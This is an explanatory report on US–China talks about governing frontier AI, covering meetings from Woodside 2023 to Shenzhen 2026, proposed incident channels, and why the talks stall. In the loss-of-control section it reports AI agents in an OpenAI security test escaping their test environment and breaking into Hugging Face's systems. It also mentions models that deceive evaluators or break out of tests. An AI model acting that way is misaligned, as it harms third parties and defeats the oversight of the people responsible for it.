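# US–China talks on governing AI: why they stall, and how the "risk of not being first" shapes national policy

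## The two leading AI powers and what there is to govern

The United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their governments have discussed the dangers on and off since 2024. Neither has accepted a binding limit on what its companies may build. The first official talks lapsed after one session in May 2024. New ones began in September 2026, while the two governments were arguing over tariffs, computer chips and the copying of American models. Many people in Washington think caution is the riskier course, because a country that slows down may end up second. That belief shapes what the US will discuss with China and what it will ask of its own companies.

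### Frontier AI and what goes into it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. A model is software that has learned patterns from a very large amount of data. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing code, answering science questions and operating a computer. An AI agent is a model that takes actions over many steps with little human supervision.

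Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, including compute, data and specialised staff. It also attributes a growing share of recent progress to work done after the initial training and to extra compute during use. A rule based only on the compute used in initial training would therefore miss part of what makes a model capable.

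Few countries have companies that can spend on this scale. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, name the US and China as the makers of the world's most powerful models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with China slightly behind. A few firms dominate the American industry, while in China the central government coordinates a larger spread of companies, according to *China's AI Policies* (2026). Chips are the input that a government can most easily stop at a border, and Washington restricts the sale of advanced ones to China through export controls, which are limits on selling or renting technology to another country.

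Finished models are much harder to restrict. A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights secret and let customers use the models over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have released models this way. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that a developer has limited power to control or withdraw copies once people have downloaded them. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily. Any agreement about open-weight models would therefore have to rely mainly on measures taken before release.

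Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. A developer sends large numbers of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models, and Beijing called the accusation groundless.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, matters a great deal to arguments about who is ahead. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a small lead could widen on its own. Developers in both countries take the idea seriously. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

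### Misuse, loss of control and military escalation

Talks could cover three separate dangers, and each would ask something different of the two governments.

In cases of misuse, an AI system works as its makers intended, but criminals or terrorists use it to do harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm that include cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Because the records come from one company and cover only its own model, they show the range of what people try but give little indication of how common it is. Among the most extreme harms, developers worry most about biological ones. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

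Neither government gains if AI helps a terrorist obtain a pathogen, so misuse is a natural place for talks to begin. But the shared interest has limits. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that state-associated attackers use the same tools as criminal groups, and it is hard to imagine either government putting its own hackers on the agenda.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, AI systems at the time lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal security test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without any human directing them to (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*,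 2026). The case falls short of the strict definition because OpenAI stopped the agents and locked away the model behind most of the activity. Two outside research groups published their own findings the same day as OpenAI's account, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

Chinese institutions describe the same danger. A safety framework from a national standards committee lists models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs points out that the article does not call for slowing down.

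AI could cause a military accident or escalation even if no criminal misuses it and no system escapes human control. Suppose an AI tool misreads a sensor during a naval stand-off, a commander acts on the reading, and the other side mistakes the result for a deliberate attack. The tools work so fast that people would have little time to find out what happened. This was already hard before AI. When American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

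The official agendas lean towards misuse and loss of control. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has commissioned a study of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control. The study has no separate heading for military escalation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar list for the talks with China, naming uncontrollable agents and non-state actors (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, 2026). Zhao thinks the talks might later reach nuclear command systems and other military uses, but he describes these as ideas from expert discussions, not agreed government positions.

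### Who decides in Washington, in Beijing and in the companies

In Washington, authority over AI starts with the president and is spread out below him. In September 2026, Donald Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". When US officials say SI, they therefore mean AI in general, not specifically AI that exceeds human ability. In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The group has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities.

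People around Trump disagree about how much to oversee AI. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, while Emil Michael of the Pentagon and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks are wary of anything that might slow development.

Bessent's Treasury leads the talks with China. The Commerce Department runs voluntary reviews of new models and has already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Commerce also rules on chip sales. When asked about approvals for Nvidia's H200 chip, Bessent said those decisions were not the Treasury's, as The Daily Signal reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

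Congress could turn voluntary steps into law, and a formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, but Clayton has said his group will consider what Congress could do, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* (2026).

In China, the Party leadership sets the direction of AI policy. In 2023 it tightened its control of science and technology by creating a Central Science and Technology Commission. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute, describes this as part of a wider move to central command. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, identifies it as the lead author and enforcer of the country's binding AI rules.

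The safety framework is guidance from TC260, a standards committee under the CAC. Binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. The planning commission and the industry ministry also shape policy. In May 2026 they joined the CAC in issuing a policy on AI agents that promoted development and security together, according to Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026). CnAISDA is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. After examining it, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Chinese leaders were concerned about safety but put innovation and growth first.

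In both countries, the expertise to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results often sit in different bodies, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. It names nine American agencies and offices that could contribute, and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or diplomacy with China.

The negotiators have changed too. In 2024 China's foreign ministry led its delegation, and the US sent the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. In 2026 Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also negotiate tariffs, lead the talks. They have the seniority to settle things, but their wider role allows linkage, which means making progress on one issue, such as AI safety, depend on concessions on another, such as chip sales. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer,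 said in September that export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion, as The Business Times reported in *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade* (2026).

Private companies control much of what an agreement would regulate. They hold the model weights, run most of the tests and choose when to release a model. They also set the level of safety investment, meaning the money, staff, compute and time they spend on preventing harm from their models, including any delay to a release. In September 2026, six American companies promised Trump that they would carry out internal evaluations and submit to outside audits and board reviews, but the pledge is voluntary. Bessent says the labs "can slow down anytime they want to."

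Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but neither country gives an independent evaluator a legal right to stay inside a lab while a model is being trained. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed such a right. Lim and Kok consider the absence of companies from the US–China talks a gap, and it is a serious one if the companies are the first to know when something has gone wrong.

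### From a dialogue to a binding limit

The least diplomacy can produce is a dialogue, a series of meetings with an agenda. Each side has to decide who speaks for it and keep attending, but no one has to change what they build. A dialogue can be official, between governments, or Track II, between experts who do not speak for their governments and can therefore suggest ideas that an official could not.

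An incident channel is an agreed way for one government to warn the other quickly of a serious AI incident. Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to establish one, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that such a channel needs only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not prior trust. He said it would consist of named contacts, emergency procedures and a scheme for classifying incidents.

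Someone also has to notice an incident before a government can warn others about it. OpenAI did not link its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, 2026, more than a week after the break-in began. Before then, Washington would have had no warning from the company to pass on.

A joint statement publicly commits both leaders to a principle in the same words. The two governments must agree on a text, and one that breaks its word faces embarrassment at worst. A statement ranks above an incident channel because it can cover how each country behaves, while a channel only passes on information. That ranking is debatable, since a working channel may prevent more harm than a statement nobody acts on.

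Separate remarks by each government are weaker than either. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

Shared standards would go further by governing work inside the labs. The two countries would have to agree on which abilities are dangerous, how to test for them and what a developer must do when a model is found to have them. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a start, although each could learn the other's methods and keep using its own. For shared standards to work, officials must be able to make companies apply them, and each side must show a competitor some of how it measures its best models.

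The strongest kind of agreement is a binding limit: a cap on compute, a ban on some type of system, or a halt when a model shows a specified ability. Each government would need a limit it can measure, the legal power to enforce it on its own companies, and verification, meaning a way to check that the other side is keeping the agreement. Each would also have to accept that keeping the agreement might mean giving up a lead or the chance to take one.

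### Being second and racing

The race argument bears on that last condition. It is the claim that being second is the greater risk, so a country should not slow or restrict its AI development. Some who make it are thinking of a decisive advantage, a lead large and lasting enough for its holder to dominate its rivals. Bessent has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins.

Critics point instead to a race dynamic, in which each side takes fewer precautions because it expects the other to do the same. Some also question where the story came from. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies have used talk of a race with China to argue for government contracts and looser regulation, and says such talk undermines cooperation.

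Some people fear being second in AI. Like Clayton in Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'* (2026), they say "the risk of not being first is high", because a rival's lead would add to the dangers and the leading country can deal with them best. Others, including the analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026), fear the race itself and respond that the two countries risk driving humanity "off a cliff" together, whichever is ahead.

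## What the two governments have agreed since 2023, and where the talks stand

American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at six meetings between November 2023 and November 2026, and their officials held two formal sessions on it. The talks have produced little, and it is often hard to tell exactly what, because the two governments rarely publish a shared text. Each issues its own summary, called a readout, and the two can differ in what they include.

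### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first commitment on November 15, 2023, in Woodside, California, when they agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI and how to make it safer. Officials then took six months to arrange a meeting.

The United States and China held their first government-to-government session on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a later newsletter post, compares the session to setting up the table. The delegations produced no joint statement, shared project or new rules. Both sides called the talks constructive, though the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about chip controls. They agreed to hold a second round when Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing in August 2024, but it had not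 taken place when Biden left office five months later.

Biden and Xi agreed on something more specific at their last meeting, in Lima on November 16, 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House wording quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. They also called for prudence in developing military AI. Beijing included the nuclear commitment in its own readout. China had never made such a statement before, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and Sullivan called it an important first step.

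The Lima pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both militaries can still use AI in systems that warn of an attack or recommend a response, and a president who acted on a false warning from such a system would still meet the pledge's requirement of human control. The leaders also set out no way for either country to show that it was complying. Little further cooperation followed over the next 18 months, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

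### The gap after Trump's return

Trump's administration was lukewarm about the AI talks after he took office in January 2025, according to Geopolitechs, and the two governments spent their time on chip exports and access to compute. Many people had expected him to restart the talks. The next session came 28 months after the one in Geneva, a gap that includes the last months of Biden's term.

Xi himself raised AI when he met Trump in South Korea on October 30, 2025, listing it among the areas where the two countries could work together, alongside telecom fraud, money laundering, illegal immigration and infectious disease. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) reported that it was unclear how the White House had responded. The resulting deal covered tariffs, fentanyl, rare earths and soybeans. Xi gave up little by making the offer, but it does show that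 AI was still on the Chinese side's agenda.

### Beijing, New York and Washington in 2026

The two presidents met in Beijing on May 14 and 15, 2026, and agreed to restart official talks. China's foreign ministry announced the plan four days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced the talks by then, but Trump and Bessent both confirmed them in interviews.

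Bessent and Trump described the talks differently. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) noted that both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs using AI. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other."

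Officials took another four months to meet. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that they would meet shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent and He Lifeng held the session in New York on September 20, during the eighth round of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese commerce ministry called it the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. That description excludes the Geneva talks, which were on a separate foreign-ministry track, so the two governments had in effect started over.

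Public accounts of the New York session gave few details beyond its tone. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). A person involved on the Chinese side later explained that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss") by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster.

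Xi arrived at the White House on September 24 and called for AI to stay "under human control", a phrase he would repeat in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that by the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, discuss the technology's risks and benefits, and hold another session on AI in November. China's foreign ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. The ministry did not tie this to AI, but the memorandum could help if a faulty AI reading made a naval accident worse.

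The presidents issued no joint statement, and each government published its own version instead. *Ce au convenit Trump și Xi și ce au evitat să discute*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, described this as a possible sign of continued wariness. People in the industry and in both American parties had urged Trump to negotiate a meaningful framework for AI, but the Los Angeles Times' *A grand display for Xi reveals the limits of Trump's summitry* (2026) reported that those calls "fell on deaf ears".

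Trump's own comments limited what the channel could lead to. On the day the results came out, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open its work to its rival. An incident channel is compatible with that position because a warning after an accident reveals only the accident, but shared testing standards would be harder to agree on because they would reveal more.

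Some observers in China thought the modest results were worthwhile. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, told CBS News that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make the relationship more durable than the leaders' personal diplomacy can. That depends on whether the working-level meetings take place.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In a New York speech on November 10, Bessent said the next summit would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share testing practices and ways of keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

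Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human control of military AI, which he ranked among the trip's main achievements.

Bessent worded the agreement in more than one way. In the fullest account, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first version would cover even a drone choosing a target or a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile. The second would probably change very little, because commanders already order major operations themselves.

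The Chinese readout supports neither version. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), the official account by Xinhua reporters 杨 and 王 (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. His wording is much broader than Bessent's because it covers all AI, but weaker because he was saying what the countries should do, not what they had agreed. The account does not mention the military use of AI. It reports that Trump proposed more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy.

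VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the military agreement. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, and nothing in the Chinese text contradicts him. But two differing descriptions on television, both from the US side, give very little basis for holding China to an agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

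The leaders could put a commitment in writing when they wanted to. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

A written rule would still have to account for how people behave under pressure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations in wartime. A person might then take part in every decision without adding anything to it.

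Trump's remarks about wider limits were even vaguer. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on the technology. Asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's report for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026). On November 20 he announced the "joint guardrails" at the White House without saying what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same briefing he said that "whoever wins SI wins."

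### The session due in November

The second working session should have followed within days. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue to begin") gave the date as November 27 and said that officials were settling the agenda and participant list, but no other outlet appears to have confirmed that date. On November 24, a photo caption in a commentary from the Chinese business publication Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), still placed the session in November. The South China Morning Post had seen no sign of a follow-up AI meeting at the Shenzhen summit itself.

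By December 5, neither government had announced that the session had taken place. Officials could have met quietly, but that would have been unusual. The Chinese commerce ministry confirmed the New York session four days after it happened. A new working group on farm trade met in Beijing on November 23 and 24, and the ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The ministry's slowest recent disclosure came on November 19, six days after a video meeting of the two countries' Board of Trade. The eight days without an announcement after November 27 therefore make a postponement somewhat more likely than a secret meeting.

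He Lifeng received Ian Bremmer, the president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, in Beijing on December 4. *Хъ Лифън се срещна с президента на „Евразия Груп“ Иън Бремър*, a short report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, describes He Lifeng talking about using the trade consultation mechanism to settle differences, but does not mention him bringing up AI. The omission means little on its own, because an official receiving a business visitor would naturally talk about trade.

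Before the session was due, Yuyuan Tantian had described what the Chinese side hoped to cover:

- **Risk grades.** The two countries would work out what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
- **Incident reporting.** They would decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if it fails to report one.
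- **Wider participation.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI governance, and more countries would have a say.

玉渊谭天 is a useful guide to Chinese thinking, but its article is not an agreed agenda. The article overlaps with Bessent's list mainly on the incident channel. Bessent wanted to exchange testing practices, which the Chinese list leaves out, and he has shown no interest in bringing in more countries. The Chinese list also goes further on incidents, since a reporting deadline with consequences for missing it would require the two governments to report incidents instead of just giving them a telephone line.

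The delay matters most for the incident channel. The two governments agreed in September to create it, and in November Bessent said they were still setting it up. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If the second session was meant to settle those questions, they probably remain open. If an AI agent had escaped from a Chinese or American lab in early December, the two governments would have had an agreement to warn each other but no publicly known procedure for doing it.

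### Summits, the UN and China's proposed organisation

The two countries' record in larger international meetings is just as uneven. In November 2023, two weeks before Woodside, both signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, at the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the US signed the ministers' statement and China did not, although the Chinese company Zhipu joined a separate set of safety commitments for developers. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the summit statement, while the US and Britain refused. In Delhi in February 2026, the US and China both endorsed a voluntary declaration that put more weight on spreading AI's benefits than on its dangers.

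The two governments' support for rules on military AI has declined steadily over a separate series of summits on the subject. Both endorsed the first summit's call to action, in The Hague in February 2023. Of the two, only the US endorsed the more detailed document from the Seoul summit in September 2024, and neither endorsed the one from the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

The United Nations offers a forum that includes nearly every country. In 2024 the US and China each supported a General Assembly resolution on AI that the other had sponsored. In August 2025 the Assembly decided to create an independent scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI, and a regular global dialogue where governments would discuss it. By February 2026 the US had turned against the project. It voted against the panel's 40 members, whom the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2.

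China has also been building its own forum. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. A year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026). China can promote to these countries its view that the UN should lead and that rules should rest on broad consensus. But they do not build the most capable models, so their agreement would do little to limit frontier AI unless the US joined.

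The Trump administration has ruled that out. At APEC in November 2026, on the same trip that produced the promise of joint guardrails, Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. This is compatible with the promise if he is willing to make a deal with Xi but not to accept rules from an international body. In that case, though, China can't use the bilateral talks to bring more countries into the conversation, as it hopes to do.

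### How far the agreements go

The previous section set out five levels of agreement: a dialogue, an incident channel, a joint statement, shared standards and a binding limit. The US and China have reached at most the third level, a joint statement.

| Result | Level | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Dialogue, promised | Led to the Geneva session |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Dialogue, held | Lapsed after one session |
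| Lima, November 2024 | Joint statement, in effect | No public rules for applying it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Dialogue, promised | Led to the New York session |
| New York, September 2026 | Dialogue, held | No announcement of the second session |
| Washington, September 2026 | Incident channel, promised | No public sign that it is working |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Separate remarks, below a joint statement | No shared text |

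The Lima nuclear pledge can arguably be treated as a joint statement. The two governments published it separately, but their versions matched closely enough that each could cite the other's words to hold it to the pledge. Neither could do that with the Shenzhen understanding. The multilateral declarations also count as joint statements, and the UN's global dialogue counts as a dialogue. No agreement that includes both countries sets a shared standard for testing frontier models or a binding limit on building them.

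Contact between the two governments has not stalled. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, after a year in which their officials held no formal AI session. The people now in charge of the talks are more senior than those who went to Geneva, and an incident channel is a practical idea that the earlier talks never reached. A delay of a week or two in holding a session is also normal in diplomacy.

The substance of the talks has stalled, however. The most specific pledge both governments have put in writing dates from November 2024, before Trump took office. Officials are known to have held two sessions on AI in the three years after Woodside, and neither follow-up took place when expected. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could easily announce a new date. Their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump,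 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the AI session has still not happened by then, scheduling is unlikely to be the reason.

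## Why the talks broke off and keep stalling

Former officials disagree about why the talks produce so little. Several blame Beijing for bringing trade grievances to a meeting about safety, one blames poor preparation, and others say that for more than a year Washington did not want to talk. These explanations fit different periods, so more than one can be right.

### Export controls at Geneva

The large American delegation arrived in Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which they saw as another attempt to hold China back. Seth Center, who led the State Department's team, gave a similar account in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He found his counterparts courteous and professional but thought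 they had chosen to "play for geopolitical advantage".

If Washington wants to talk about safety more than Beijing does, Beijing can link the talks to something it wants in return, most obviously chips. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Chinese delegates hoped to get export controls lifted, and that the US rejected a trade of "chips for safety". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, put more weight on suspicion than on bargaining. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Their suspicion had a basis, because the US was proposing restraint in the name of safety while already restricting China's access to chips.

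The Americans also had complaints. Before the meeting, a US official said the delegation would raise the Chinese military's growing interest in AI, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. Officials also stressed that Washington's own policies were not up for negotiation, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024). Most detailed accounts of the session come from American participants, and a Chinese official could fairly reply that the US had ruled out the subject China most wanted to discuss.

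Linkage did not stop the two governments from agreeing on the nuclear pledge in Lima six months later, even though the US had refused to trade chips for safety. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the pledge took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so China had to distance itself from a partner to agree to it. Beijing's interest in American chips has also become less straightforward. By May 2026, Chinese regulators were stopping some companies from buying Nvidia chips because they worried about giving Washington leverage, Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*

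The new talks are part of the trade negotiations, so a dispute over tariffs could now delay a meeting on AI even if nobody planned to bargain one against the other. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping export controls out of the safety talks entirely. It notes that Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who favours tighter controls, agrees.

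### What counts as safety, and who decides

The two governments can use the same words about AI and want different things. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, gives the example of "secure and controllable", a phrase Xi used about AI in July 2026. It could mean protecting the people who use a system, or protecting China's own technology industry and national security from foreign threats. Under the second meaning, replacing American chips with Chinese ones would count as a safety measure.

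The two governments have also had different priorities. American officials have tended to worry about cyber weaknesses and loss of control, while Chinese officials have tended to worry about regime stability and self-reliance in hardware, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

Chinese officials and scholars also object to Washington writing the definitions. At Geneva, the Chinese side argued that the United Nations should lead AI governance, according to the foreign ministry's account, translated by Geopolitechs. Xi has since warned against "overstretching the national security concept". Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, has said that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. The suspicion is plausible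 because American officials have already cited national security to justify blacklists and chip controls.

Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, has set out what China might accept instead. She wants both sides to share incident reports and methods for testing models, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She argues that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the US had defined alone, and warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. Cai does not speak for the government, but her demand for reciprocity is close to what Xi and the state-linked commentators say.

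The disagreement over which dangers are real has narrowed since 2024. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that the first version of China's safety framework, in 2024, had very little on misuse or loss of control, and that the 2025 version had more on both. People involved told him the subject was on the agenda but officials were undecided about it. The next version also included recursive self-improvement, according to *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* in The Indian Express. Singer writes that the Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.

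Sheehan and Gewirtz disagree about how far this convergence will go. Sheehan tentatively suggested that Chinese leaders worry less than Americans about foreign terrorists, and so care less about a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. Gewirtz replied that the Party plans obsessively for worst cases. He thinks Chinese officials have been less worried because they assume AI adds little to existing weapons. Test results could change their minds if Gewirtz is right, but better evidence about the models would make less difference if Sheehan is.

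The Lima pledge was possible partly because everyone knows what a decision to use a nuclear weapon is. But the incident channel needs settled definitions of "serious incident" and "loss of control", and neither term has one.

### Diplomats, engineers and absent companies

Another common explanation for how the Geneva talks went is that the wrong people attended. According to Singer, the US brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign-policy experts. MacCarthy and Schonander say this is why the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Diplomats can discuss export controls at length, but they can't say much about how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge.

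The official list of participants complicates this story. China's delegation included the science ministry, the industry ministry, the planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). But the foreign ministry led the delegation, so the regulators may have had little say over the agenda.

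Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks poor preparation was the bigger problem. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of what they would discuss and achieve. That makes Washington partly responsible. Poor preparation is also much easier to fix than mistrust, since officials can settle an agenda before they meet.

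Companies were also absent from the talks. David Edelman of MIT told Hass that "intergovernmental" usually means companies and civil society are not invited. That suits AI less well than it suited nuclear weapons, because AI is developed by private companies rather than states. Officials may not know what they can safely tell the other side about testing, so Singer wants the US government to work closely with developers to avoid accidentally giving away their secrets.

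The absence of companies from the talks would hold up an agreement on testing or incident reports, but it doesn't explain why the dialogue lapsed in 2024. The Lima pledge required nothing of developers, and unofficial experts supplied some of the missing knowledge. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told KPBS that the pledge was possible only because of years of quiet Track II discussion.

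### Calls that went unanswered

China often cuts off contact with the US during a crisis, when contact would be most useful. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate dialogues, according to Kimmel. In February 2023 the US shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed into its airspace. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had agreed to set up in 2008, but China refused the call.

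Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, offer several reasons for this behaviour:

- **Encouraging risk.** Chinese leaders think a crisis line makes the US more willing to operate near China, as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed.
- **Leverage.** Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain a stronger position, and a quick call could waste it.
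- **Central control.** Officials lower down will not talk to Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

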